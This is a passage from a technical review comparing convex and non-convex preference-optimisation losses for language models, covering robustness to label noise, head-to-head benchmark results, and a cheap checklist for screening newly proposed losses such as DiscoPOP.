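| UltraFeedback, 0% | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
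| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

The three non-convex losses did at least as well as the three convex ones at every noise level, including without added flips. Nishimori and colleagues found that DPO, cDPO and rDPO were significantly worse than the best method in all eight rows (t-tests at the 5% level). Each figure is an average over ten seeds, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 2.2 points.

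Those seeds varied only how the model sampled its answers, not how it trained, so the t-tests probably overstate the evidence. All losses also shared one β and one learning rate, which may suit some better than others. The rDPO formula in the paper's appendix adds the opposite-label term instead of subtracting it, which gives a multiple of cDPO. If the code does the same, the results in the rDPO column aren't for rDPO.

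The sigmoid loss's lead over DPO grows with noise, from 1.3 to 2.5 points on HH and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of the lead is present before any labels are flipped. Noise already in the data could explain this initial lead, since *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH is inconsistent. An advantage of the sigmoid loss unrelated to noise could explain it equally well.

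The gaps are much smaller than on MNIST. One likely reason is that the language models saw each pair only once, so they had less chance to memorise wrong labels than the MNIST models did over 100 epochs.

### Losses that let the pull fade

Liang and colleagues were wary of using the sigmoid loss alone, because it pushes predicted preferences to extremes. They also thought that DPO's strong weighting of misranked pairs might help on clean data. Their loss combines the two:

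f(z) = [4α/(1 + α)²]·[log(1 + e^(−z)) + α/(1 + e^z)], with α = 14 by default.

Fujisawa and colleagues wanted the pull to vanish completely. They use an influence function, which measures how far the trained parameters move when a small share of flipped pairs enters the data. They call a loss redescending if this influence goes to zero as the model's disagreement with a flipped label grows without limit. Their method, Hölder-DPO, has this property. With p = σ(z), it minimises

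f(z) = −(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ).

The slope is −γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)², which goes to zero at very negative margins. At the default γ = 2, f(z) + f(−z) = −1, so the loss is also symmetric. The table gives each loss's weight on a pair as a multiple of its weight at z = 0.

| Loss | z = −10 | z = −3 | z = −1 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| ROPO loss, α = 14 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
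| Sigmoid | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | Below 0.0000001 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

No convex loss with f′(0) < 0 can be redescending, because its weight at negative margins is at least its weight at zero. The unhinged loss keeps its minimum under uniform flips, but its pull never fades. Fading influence is therefore a kind of robustness that does require non-convexity. (None of the losses in the table has a dip like the one that may trap noisy pairs under DiscoPOP.)

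Fujisawa and colleagues write that no earlier alignment method is redescending, meaning that a pair's gradient fades to zero as the model misranks it more badly. They check DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and a variant called Dr. DPO, but not the plain sigmoid loss, which is redescending. The ROPO loss isn't, because its weight on a pair never falls below about a quarter of its starting value. That floor also keeps training from stalling on badly misranked pairs.

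Liang and colleagues combined their loss with two further steps, removing the pairs with the highest losses and adding pairs built from newly sampled answers. They tested the parts separately on Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, using win rates on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60% | 86.21% | 82.67% |
| ROPO loss only | 89.19% | 87.58% | 86.34% |
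| Loss and filtering | 89.44% | 88.20% | 88.07% |
| Full method | 91.06% | 88.63% | 87.70% |

With 40% of preference labels flipped, the loss alone beats DPO by 3.7 points. With no added flips, it trails DPO by 1.4 points, although that DPO figure comes from a separately published model. The loss contributes more than filtering at both 20% and 40% flips, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part.

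Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, and trained two larger models with LoRA. Hölder-DPO's win rates were 63.1% on Ministral-8B and 64.7% on NeMo-12B, compared with 58.0% and 60.2% for DPO. Its average reward across ten seeds on film reviews also fell less than the other methods' as noise increased.

Their method also estimates how many labels are wrong and treats the pairs with the lowest likelihood under the trained model as mislabelled. On the film reviews, with 40% of labels flipped, it estimated the flip rate at only 24%, but 93% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. On HH, it estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. After they removed the flagged pairs, DPO trained on the remaining data outperformed Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. A non-convex loss may therefore be more useful for finding bad labels than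 for the final training run.

### Hard pairs and uneven noise

A preference loss depends only on the margin, so it can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label that is hard to learn. The sigmoid loss gives both the same small weight, so training may fail to fit a correctly labelled pair like the eleventh in the earlier example.

How much a non-convex loss helps with wrong labels depends on how good the model already is. At a reward margin of z = −3, the Bradley-Terry model gives the answer labeled as preferred a 4.7% chance of being better. With a flip rate of 20%, the chance that the label is right is about 17%, so ignoring it seems sensible. But that calculation assumes the model's margins are accurate. If the model makes systematic mistakes, training will ignore the pairs that could correct them.

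Fujisawa and colleagues make a similar assumption explicit. Their method for estimating the flip rate requires the correct model to assign flipped labels a probability close to zero. This is reasonable for blatant errors but not for pairs on which raters split 60–40. Many of the removed HH pairs they inspected were ambiguous rather than clearly mislabelled, because both answers provided information in response to a harmful request.

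Most of the theorems also assume that every label is equally likely to flip. *RE-PO* lists less uniform sources of noise, including inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and adversarial feedback. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that raters probably make more mistakes when two answers are similar. If pair i has its own flip rate εᵢ, the expected symmetric loss is the average of

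(1 − 2εᵢ)f(zᵢ) + εᵢK.

Pairs with noisier labels now count for less. If every εᵢ is below ½ and the model can fit all the correct preferences at once, the best ranking stays the same. If the model can't fit them all, the reweighting can move the minimum. If raters usually get a certain kind of pair wrong, for instance because they favour long answers, εᵢ exceeds ½ for those pairs and a symmetric loss trains the model to prefer the wrong answer.

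Bounded losses can still limit the damage from uneven noise. In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) allow a fraction of the labels to come from an arbitrary distribution that can differ from pair to pair. They replace the logistic loss with squared error on the predicted probability, which is the Savage loss up to a constant factor, and use the margin from χPO instead of the usual βρ. They prove what they describe as the first meaningful guarantee for a preference method under this kind of corruption, and they credit the bounded loss for it. The guarantee limits how much reward the policy can lose, but the minimum of the loss may still move from where clean labels would put it.

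## Do convex and non-convex losses give different results when compared directly?

In Nishimori and colleagues' experiments, the non-convex losses beat DPO even without added label noise, but all the losses used the same β and learning rate. Experiments that tune each loss separately are better evidence of whether convexity matters.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires training the same starting model on the same data with the same optimiser for every loss. β and the learning rate then need tuning for each loss, because a given β places different losses on very different parts of their curves. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) added and tuned a β in ASFT, a preference method that originally had none (equivalent to β = 1). This raised ASFT's win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 percentage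 points, while the same change to ORPO, a related method, gained only 7.0 points.

Each loss also needs several training runs with different random seeds. In the DiscoPOP experiments, two models trained with DPO's loss differed by 3.5 points in length-controlled win rate. If that gap is typical, the standard deviation between runs is about 2.5 points, and it takes about a dozen runs per loss to reduce the standard error of the difference between two losses to 1 point. Sampling more answers from one trained model doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

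A comparison of stability should also count failed runs. DiscoPOP failed at three of the nine β values in the IMDb experiment, but a table of each loss's best score would leave that out.

### Six losses on a summarisation task

Tang and colleagues compared the logistic, squared, hinge, exponential and Savage losses, along with the truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 − z)². Of these, only the Savage loss is non-convex.

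An 11-billion-parameter model, trained to judge pairs of summaries, relabelled a summarisation dataset. Much smaller policies then trained on the new labels for 20,000 steps, at two learning rates and with β ranging from 0.01 to 100. Every 2,000 steps, the judge model compared each policy's summaries with those of a strong fixed opponent.

For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences. The losses differed mainly in their best β, which was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others.

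Convexity doesn't explain these differences. At large β, the non-convex Savage loss let the policy drift about as far as the convex logistic and exponential losses did. The squared and truncated quadratic losses kept it closest to the reference, with the hinge loss in between. Tang and colleagues found a similar split in a toy problem with three answers and perfectly consistent preferences. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses drove the policy to give the best answer every time, while the other three kept it closer to the reference. The two groups differ in their slope at large positive margins, which stays negative for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses but reaches zero or turns positive for the rest.

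Some pairs probably did enter the Savage loss's non-convex region. The loss is concave below z = −0.69, which at β = 10 corresponds to ρ = −0.07, so a pair enters the region almost as soon as its ρ falls below zero. At ρ = −1, the pair's weight is about 0.04% of its starting weight, whereas under the logistic loss it is twice its starting weight. If the Savage loss's best β was near 10, it reached a similar peak despite giving almost no weight to misranked pairs.

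The experiment could have missed modest differences. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. Tang and colleagues also used the 90th percentile over training as the best performance at each β, so a loss could have produced several bad checkpoints without ranking lower.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the original human labels, using PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries. The losses again had similar peaks, this time at β between 0.1 and 1, and performed mostly alike head to head at β = 0.1. When β is this low, a pair has to move much further to reach the Savage loss's concave region, so non-convexity had less chance to affect the results. They concluded that choosing the right β seems more important than choosing the loss.

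### Losses that treat each answer separately

Some non-convex losses are already in use, but they are functions of each answer's reward rather than of the margin. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, learns from answers marked individually as desirable or undesirable. Write r for an answer's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and b for a baseline estimated from the batch. As *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) sets out, KTO's losses are

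desirable answer: 1 − σ(r − b)

undesirable answer: 1 − σ(b − r),

each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Both are sigmoid losses, so they are non-convex in r.

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, has a version called APO-Zero that trains on pairs with the loss

−σ(r_chosen) + σ(r_rejected).

Up to a constant, this is KTO with the baseline fixed at zero and equal weights.

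If the two rewards move by equal amounts in opposite directions, r_chosen = z/2 and r_rejected = −z/2, and APO-Zero becomes a rescaled sigmoid loss in the margin z. Otherwise its gradient depends on the individual rewards as well as the margin. For example, a pair with rewards 1 and −1 has the same margin as a pair with rewards −3 and −5, but the gradient with respect to the chosen reward has magnitude 0.20 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second. A correctly ranked pair can therefore have a small gradient if training has lowered the probabilities of both answers. Results for KTO and APO are thus evidence about sigmoid-shaped losses, but they only partly answer whether convexity in the margin matters.

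Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, of which only APO-Zero has a loss that is not convex in the scores it uses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their losses depend on the difference between two answers' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise and score each answer separately.

The main experiments covered at least six values of β and usually four learning rates per method, then compared the best configurations. The table compares APO-Zero with the seven convex methods. ArenaHard is a benchmark in which another model judges answers to difficult prompts, and the maths figures are average success rates over six benchmarks.

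| Test | APO-Zero | Other pointwise methods | Pairwise methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3B, win rate | 92.6% | 87.2–91.8% | 90.2–91.6% |
| ArenaHard, Llama 8B, win rate | 17.3% | 13.5–15.2% | 19.0–21.5% |
| Maths, Qwen 7B | 28.4% | 28.6–29.4% | 28.9–30.2% |
| Maths, Qwen 14B | 30.8% | 30.8–31.0% | 31.5–32.8% |

APO-Zero has the highest win rate on summaries, but with 500 test posts its lead over the next method is within the noise. On ArenaHard it does better than the other pointwise methods and worse than the pairwise ones. On maths it is last at 7B and level with the other pointwise methods at 14B.

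The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is more consistent. With the 8B Llama model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on ArenaHard. If the distinction made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 70 (1.4%). The same split appeared with Mistral 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower the scores of all answers to a prompt, which does not change their ranking. APO-Zero's deficit against DPO could therefore come from its pointwise form.

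The tuned value of β also made APO-Zero's shape less important. Its best β on the 8B model was 0.003, so an answer whose log-probability has changed by 100 has a reward of magnitude 0.3, where the sigmoid's slope is only 2% below its maximum. Unless log-probabilities changed by several hundred, APO-Zero's loss was almost linear in the reward during training, well away from its plateaus.

The search may also have missed some methods' best settings. APO-Zero did best at the lowest learning rate tested in every Llama and Mistral experiment, so an even lower one might have worked better. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tested with the 8B model. To check that the ranking didn't depend on one lucky configuration per method, Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the results of each method's three best configurations on the 8B model, and the pairwise methods still did better. The maths results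 are averages over four seeds, but the seeds seem to have been used for sampling answers rather than for training.

### Losses found by evolution

The DiscoPOP search used a language model to propose new formulas. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, instead represented part of the loss by a small neural network and evolved its weights. They used only increasing activation functions and non-negative weights, so the loss could never rise with the margin, but they did not require it to be convex.

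The search took place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn to walk without using one leg. It learned from 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, ranked by a simulated judge. The robot initially scored 1,700 on the new task, and an agent trained directly on that task scored 3,900. Each generation of the search trained 256 robots with slightly different losses and used their true scores to improve the loss.

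Alfano and colleagues describe two of the evolved shapes, and neither resembles a standard preference loss. DPO's gradient is largest on misranked pairs, but these losses keep pushing harder as the margin grows. The one evolved on pairs of mixed quality is approximately

f(d) = −1.7d − 0.33d² − 0.36d³,

plus a term that raises the probability of the chosen walk. Here d is log π(chosen) − log π(rejected), with no reference model. The loss falls everywhere but is concave for every d above about −0.31. Its slope has size 1.7 at d = 0 and 13.4 at d = 3, so the better a pair is ranked, the more it counts.

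In the loss evolved with 30% of labels flipped, only the term for the chosen walk acts on misranked pairs. The loss's slope also steepens as the margin grows. (The paper's simplified formula has a d² term that would push misranked pairs the wrong way, but setting it to zero for negative d makes the formula agree with the description and the monotonicity constraint.) Without a convexity constraint, evolution therefore did not preserve convexity over most of the range.

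In a parallel search, Alfano and colleagues kept the convex logistic function and evolved only the rest of the objective. The result was always close to CPO, an existing method that adds a term for the chosen answer to the logistic loss. The table shows average scores and standard errors over 25 trained robots.

| Loss | Clean pairs | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
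| DPO | 3,528 ± 58 | 2,766 ± 89 | 3,082 ± 80 | 1,519 ± 140 |
| Logistic, evolved on mixed quality | 3,206 ± 330 | 3,153 ± 274 | 1,319 ± 714 | −3,967 ± 382 |
| Free shape, evolved on mixed quality | 3,560 ± 333 | 3,627 ± 79 | 3,371 ± 410 | 2,681 ± 251 |
| Logistic, evolved on 10% flipped | 3,789 ± 60 | 3,210 ± 60 | 3,813 ± 47 | 3,279 ± 83 |
| Free shape, evolved on 10% flipped | 3,861 ± 79 | 3,075 ± 87 | 3,724 ± 59 | 1,771 ± 107 |
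| Free shape, evolved on 30% flipped | 3,931 ± 69 | 3,244 ± 55 | 3,834 ± 82 | 3,417 ± 82 |

The two pairs of matched searches gave opposite results. On mixed-quality data, removing the restriction on the loss's shape improved the average in every column. When the search used data with 10% of labels flipped, the logistic version did slightly better on that data and far better with 30% flipped. The loss evolved with 30% of labels flipped has the best average in three of the four columns, but its lead over the logistic version evolved at 10% is small. Much of the improvement over DPO therefore seems possible with a loss that is convex in the margin.

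Each average covers 25 separately trained robots, so its standard error also roughly indicates how stable training was. A standard error of 333 means a standard deviation of about 1,700 between robots, so some runs probably failed. Convex losses also had large standard errors, including 322 for ORPO on clean pairs and 752 for SimPO with 10% of labels flipped.

KTO scored lowest on clean pairs, at 1,534, which is below the robot's starting score. With 30% of labels flipped, it fell only to 1,442, so the run seems to have stalled. The sigmoid may be the cause, because each walk has 1,000 steps, and small changes at each step can add up to a large change in r that pushes a sigmoid onto its plateau. But DPO also had the advantage of first imitating the chosen walks for ten epochs, and the paper does not list KTO among the methods that did so. Imitation alone scored 3,287.

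Alfano and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the evolved losses with a free shape "performed poorly" on language models. They suggest that these losses over-optimise when the data cover only a small part of what a model could write. The losses had also evolved on a narrow range of log-probabilities and behaved less regularly outside it.

A method designed by hand after studying the evolved losses did transfer. It starts by imitating the chosen answers and gradually switches to SimPO's logistic loss. On Mistral-7B, its best version won 41.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4, compared with 32.8% for DPO. Correcting for length reduced the lead to about one point, 30.6% against 29.5%. All methods used β = 0.05. The preference part of this method is convex in its margin, so its success is not evidence for a non-convex loss.

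### Varying only the convexity

None of these comparisons includes DiscoPOP, so the evidence for its final performance still comes only from tests that Lu and colleagues ran. The comparisons also don't isolate convexity. The logistic and Savage losses are the closest match and behave alike near zero, but the Savage loss flattens out at negative margins and its slope shrinks faster at positive ones.

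Gorbatovski and colleagues show how a more controlled test could work. To check whether pairing the answers mattered, they kept the same score and changed only whether the loss used the difference between two scores or each score separately. With the 14B Qwen model, using the difference was better by 2.4 points for one kind of score and 0.9 for another.

An equally clean test of convexity is harder to design, because convexity is a property of the slope, and no one can change it while keeping the slope the same everywhere. It is possible, however, to fix the slope at zero, its limits at both ends and its upper bound. One loss that does this is

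f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.4e^(−z²).

The added term changes the logistic loss only at moderate margins. The new loss still falls everywhere, has a slope of −0.5 at zero, and is never steeper than 1. But it is concave around zero, and it roughly swaps the weights on either side:

| Loss | Weight at z = −0.7 | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
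| With the added term | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

This is the kind of weighting that DiscoPOP and PADLL share, without DiscoPOP's dip or PADLL's jump. If the two losses performed alike, this kind of non-convexity would not matter much in practice. If they performed differently, that would show that the weighting of moderately ranked pairs matters even when the loss has no dip or plateau. The test would need a β that spreads the margins over this range, since both losses are close to straight lines at very small β.

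A well-equipped group could run such a test. Trying six values of β and four learning rates for each of two losses would take 48 runs, and 12 more seeds for each loss at its best setting would bring the total to 72. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that each of their configurations took three to six hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, the whole test would take 72 to 144 GPU-days, compared with about 651 for their study.

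## What is worth checking about a newly proposed loss before training with it?

A controlled comparison on that scale takes too much compute to run on every new loss, and the DiscoPOP search alone produced about a hundred. Checking whether a formula is convex in the margin takes seconds. The check's value as a screening test depends on which bad losses it accepts and which good ones it rejects.

### What a convexity check gets wrong

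The table shows the results of the convexity check and five others for seven losses. The training outcomes come from experiments by Tang, Wu, Pipano, Nishimori, Lu and their colleagues. For PADLL, the slope is the one that automatic differentiation computes.

| Loss | Convex? | Right slope sign at zero? | Monotone? | Bounded slope? | Calibrated? | Finite in 32-bit arithmetic? | Known training outcome |
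|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if coded as a log-sigmoid | Standard choice; got worse in long runs on summaries |
| Exponential | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, infinite below z ≈ −88.7 | Similar peak to logistic on summaries; diverges in a two-pair example |
| Squared | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, at any realistic margin | Similar peak to logistic on summaries; MT-Bench 7.84, against 7.89 for DPO |
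| Sigmoid | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better than DPO on two chat datasets |
| Ramp | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Level with DPO or better on the same datasets |
| PADLL | No | Yes | No, jumps up at zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | About level with DPO at β = 0.05 |
| DiscoPOP | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, NaN below z ≈ −88.7 | About level with DPO at β = 0.05; failed at three of nine β values on IMDb |

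A convexity check would rule out the sigmoid, ramp and PADLL losses, which all trained well, and would allow the exponential loss, whose slope is unbounded. It would also rule out DiscoPOP, but DiscoPOP failed at β = 0.01 because its loss rises with the margin around zero, which a monotonicity check would find more directly.

Checking that PADLL is calibrated takes a short calculation, because the loss jumps upward and the argument for monotone losses doesn't apply. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, the average loss is 0.405 at the best positive margin and 0.430 at the best negative one. The gap widens as agreement rises, so the margin that minimizes the average loss always has the right sign.

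The run log that Lu and colleagues published contains a plainer example of a bad convex loss. GPT-4 tried to add label smoothing to the logistic loss, and its code amounts to

f(z) = log(1 + e^z) − 0.45z.

This loss is convex, but its slope at zero is +0.05 and its minimum is at z = −0.20, so training with it teaches the model a slight preference for the rejected answers. The resulting model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench, while the eight losses before it in the log had scored between 7.52 and 7.87. This is a single run, but the wrong slope is the most likely cause of the low score, and evaluating the slope at zero would have revealed the error before training.

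### An inexpensive procedure

The checks below need only the loss's code. GPT-4's losses take four log-probabilities as input. You can test one at a given ρ by setting both reference log-probabilities to 0, the chosen answer's to ρ/2 and the rejected answer's to −ρ/2.

```
check that f depends only on ρ and β, and that f(ρ, β) = f(2ρ, β/2)

for each β that training will use:
    for z from −20 to 20 in steps of 0.01:
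        ρ = z/β
        record f and its automatic derivative df/dρ
    report every interval of ρ where df/dρ > 0
    report every jump in f that the derivative does not explain
    for z in −1000, −100, −50, 50, 100, 1000:
        report f or df/dρ if it is infinite or NaN
    for η in 0.55, 0.60, ..., 0.95:
        C(z) = η·f(z) + (1 − η)·f(−z)
        report η if C is lowest at z ≤ 0

train briefly at the lowest, a middle and the highest β, with DPO as a control
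```

The grid has about 36,000 points for nine values of β, and a laptop can evaluate them in seconds. Each training run in the DiscoPOP search took half an hour on eight GPUs.

The first check is whether the loss depends only on βρ, meaning that it gives the same value for two inputs with the same margin βρ but different β. GPT-4's code for five of the seven best losses, including DiscoPOP, fails this check. Lu and colleagues warned that such a loss changes shape with β and may not converge, and they recommended making the language model multiply ρ by β first. This helps DiscoPOP at high β, because the slope of GPT-4's original version grows exponentially at negative margins once β exceeds 1.

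At low β, the correction makes DiscoPOP's dip worse. With β = 0.01, the original code pushes the margin the wrong way between ρ = −4.1 and ρ = 3.4, and the corrected version does so between −11.9 and 7.2. The IMDb run that got stuck used the corrected version, so passing this check did not prevent the failure. A loss can also fail the check harmlessly, as the original IPO loss does, because its two values differ only by a constant factor.

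A search for wrong-sign intervals would have flagged DiscoPOP's failure at β = 0.01. But it finds one such interval, around the starting point z = 0, at all nine β values, and DiscoPOP converged at six of them. Finding an interval is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that training will fail. The interval's width in ρ is more informative. On IMDb, training succeeded with a width of 7.6 (at β = 0.025) but failed with a width of 19 (at β = 0.01). The maximum workable width will differ for other models and learning rates, because it depends on how far one update moves ρ.

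Some wrong-sign intervals are deliberate. The squared loss has one beyond its target of z = 1. *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* proposes a loss that also has its minimum at z = 1 but then rises gently towards zero as the margin grows. This loss is not monotone, because it falls and then rises, and it is not convex, because a convex function that starts rising keeps rising without limit. A strict requirement of either convexity or monotonicity would therefore reject it.

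The check for jumps catches PADLL, but that flag is harmless, because the computed gradient omits the jump.

Testing a new loss at extreme inputs can reveal numerical failures. DiscoPOP's code, for example, returns NaN at z = −100, which probably caused the collapse at β = 2.5 and 5. The test should use the same number format as the training run and check the gradient as well as the loss. Code that selects between two formulas can return a finite loss but a NaN gradient, which comes from the formula it did not select.

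Minimising the conditional risk C over a grid catches losses such as (z − 1)²(z + 2)² + z, which has the right slope at zero (−3) but a deeper minimum on the wrong side. At η = 0.95, its C is lowest near z = −1.9. This check would have flagged none of DiscoPOP's failures, because that loss is calibrated. A lowest value at the positive end of the grid, as with the sigmoid loss, is not an error.

Short training runs would have caught all three failures, but only at the β values where they occur. The search kept β at 0.05, which Lu and colleagues say is the likely reason for the trouble at other values. Training with the new loss and with DPO at three values of β each would take about three hours on four GPUs for the IMDb task. The share of pairs with a positive margin, the most negative margin and the gradient norm are worth logging.

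Such trials can reveal a collapse, but they are poor at ranking losses that train normally. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) had a language model rewrite the gradient code of a loss for ranking hotels in search results. Scores improved steadily on the small dataset used for selection. But on about 60,000 held-out queries, the best new loss beat its starting point by only 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.76), and random search did at least as well. Single components of the loss changed the score by 0.0005 to 0.008, while the measurement noise was ±0.007 to 0.009.

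The DiscoPOP search may have had the same problem. The MT-Bench scores of its seven best losses span 0.078 points, which is also the gap between the two models trained with DPO's loss.

### What loss-discovery systems check

The DiscoPOP pipeline ran unit tests on each loss, such as whether it returned one value per pair, and sent any error message back to GPT-4. These tests did not catch a wrong slope in the label-smoothing loss. GPT-4's first version had the right slope sign at zero, but the test rejected it because it returned a single average. The second version passed despite having the wrong slope, and the pipeline used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 then wrote that label smoothing might not suit the task, although the fault was in its own code. Another loss, PFL, also passed even though it left out β.

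More recent systems have added other filters:

- Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) evolved a loss that balances the load between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. To avoid wasted runs, it rejects programs too similar to earlier ones, using text embeddings and a language model as judge.
- Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had language models propose 63 variants of GRPO. Their system screens proposals for logical consistency, feasibility, novelty and expected improvement, then checks that the code matches the idea.
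- Patel and Patel's system gives a score of zero to candidates with infinite gradients, and the next prompt explains what went wrong.

Only the last of these filters is a mathematical test, and it detects a bad gradient only after training has produced one. None of the criteria above concerns the sign of the slope. Some very poor variants also passed Xia and colleagues' screening. One scored 14.1 on their combined maths measure, compared with 47.8 for GRPO, and another, designed to avoid extreme updates, scored 34.5.

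*DiscoGen* (2026), which generates algorithm-discovery tasks for AI agents, similarly reports that the algorithms that scored best on the tasks used for discovery generally did not transfer well to new ones.

The monotonicity constraint in Alfano and colleagues' search controls the slope's sign but not its size. Their building blocks include e^x and x³, so the slope can still be unbounded.

Some work outside loss design screens candidates more strictly. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses certificate checks to decide which candidates a search accepts. A similar rule could work for a loss with a simple formula, because interval arithmetic can prove the sign of the loss's slope over a whole range of margins, while a grid checks only the sampled points. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) sorted candidate functions by properties such as boundedness and monotonicity, and found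 that the non-monotone ones led to higher training loss. Those functions are part of the network rather than the loss, so the finding is at most an analogy for preference losses.

### Losses that depend on the rest of the batch

A grid of margins describes a loss only if each pair's loss depends on that pair's margin alone. Three of the seven best losses from the DiscoPOP search do not meet this condition. AQFL blends the logistic and hinge losses in proportions that depend on the mean and standard deviation of ρ in the batch. DBAQL blends the logistic and exponential losses according to the variance. AQL uses the batch mean, but this shifts its formula by less than 0.01 in ρ, so a grid still describes it well.

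In the Gemma runs, each GPU processed two pairs at a time, so statistics such as the variance came from just two pairs. A grid can miss an effect like the one in DBAQL, which gives the logistic loss more weight as the variance rises. Near zero, the logistic loss is the lower of the two losses, so gradient descent can reduce the total loss by pushing the two pairs apart.

Suppose a batch has two pairs, one at ρ = 0 and the other at ρ = 1, with β = 0.05. The slope of the average loss is +0.053 with respect to the first pair's ρ and −0.087 with respect to the second's, so a gradient descent step lowers the first pair's ρ when it should raise it. This effect vanishes if both pairs have the same ρ. If the whole grid is evaluated as one batch, the variance is so large that DBAQL looks like a logistic loss.

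A better test for such losses is to draw random batches of the size each GPU will process, differentiate the average loss with respect to each ρ, and count how often the derivative has the wrong sign. GRPO variants need a similar test because they normalise rewards within a group.

PFL uses no batch statistics but applies different formulas depending on whether the policy already ranks the pair correctly, so each formula can have its own grid. The formula for misranked pairs is a hinge loss that goes flat at ρ = 1. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 10 units of log-probability, the pair stops contributing to the gradient long before the policy ranks it correctly.

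### The case against strict rules

A strict convexity rule would have excluded DiscoPOP and PADLL, the two losses that Lu and colleagues found most consistent. DiscoPOP averaged higher than DPO on five of the eight win rates for AlpacaEval and TL;DR. Those leads are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they give no reason to discard the loss at β = 0.05. Of the seven best losses, the rule would have kept only CELL, one of the weaker ones, which did worse than DPO on all eight win rates.

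A monotonicity rule would also exclude DiscoPOP. It may exclude PADLL too, depending on whether the rule is applied to the loss's value or to its computed slope. The slope is the better choice, since it determines the update.

A discovery system could instead send the flag back to the language model, as Patel and Patel's system does with infinite gradients. For DiscoPOP, the message would give the interval where the slope is positive and its width in ρ at each β. The version with the exponential part lowered by 0.31 would pass a slope check but fail a convexity rule.
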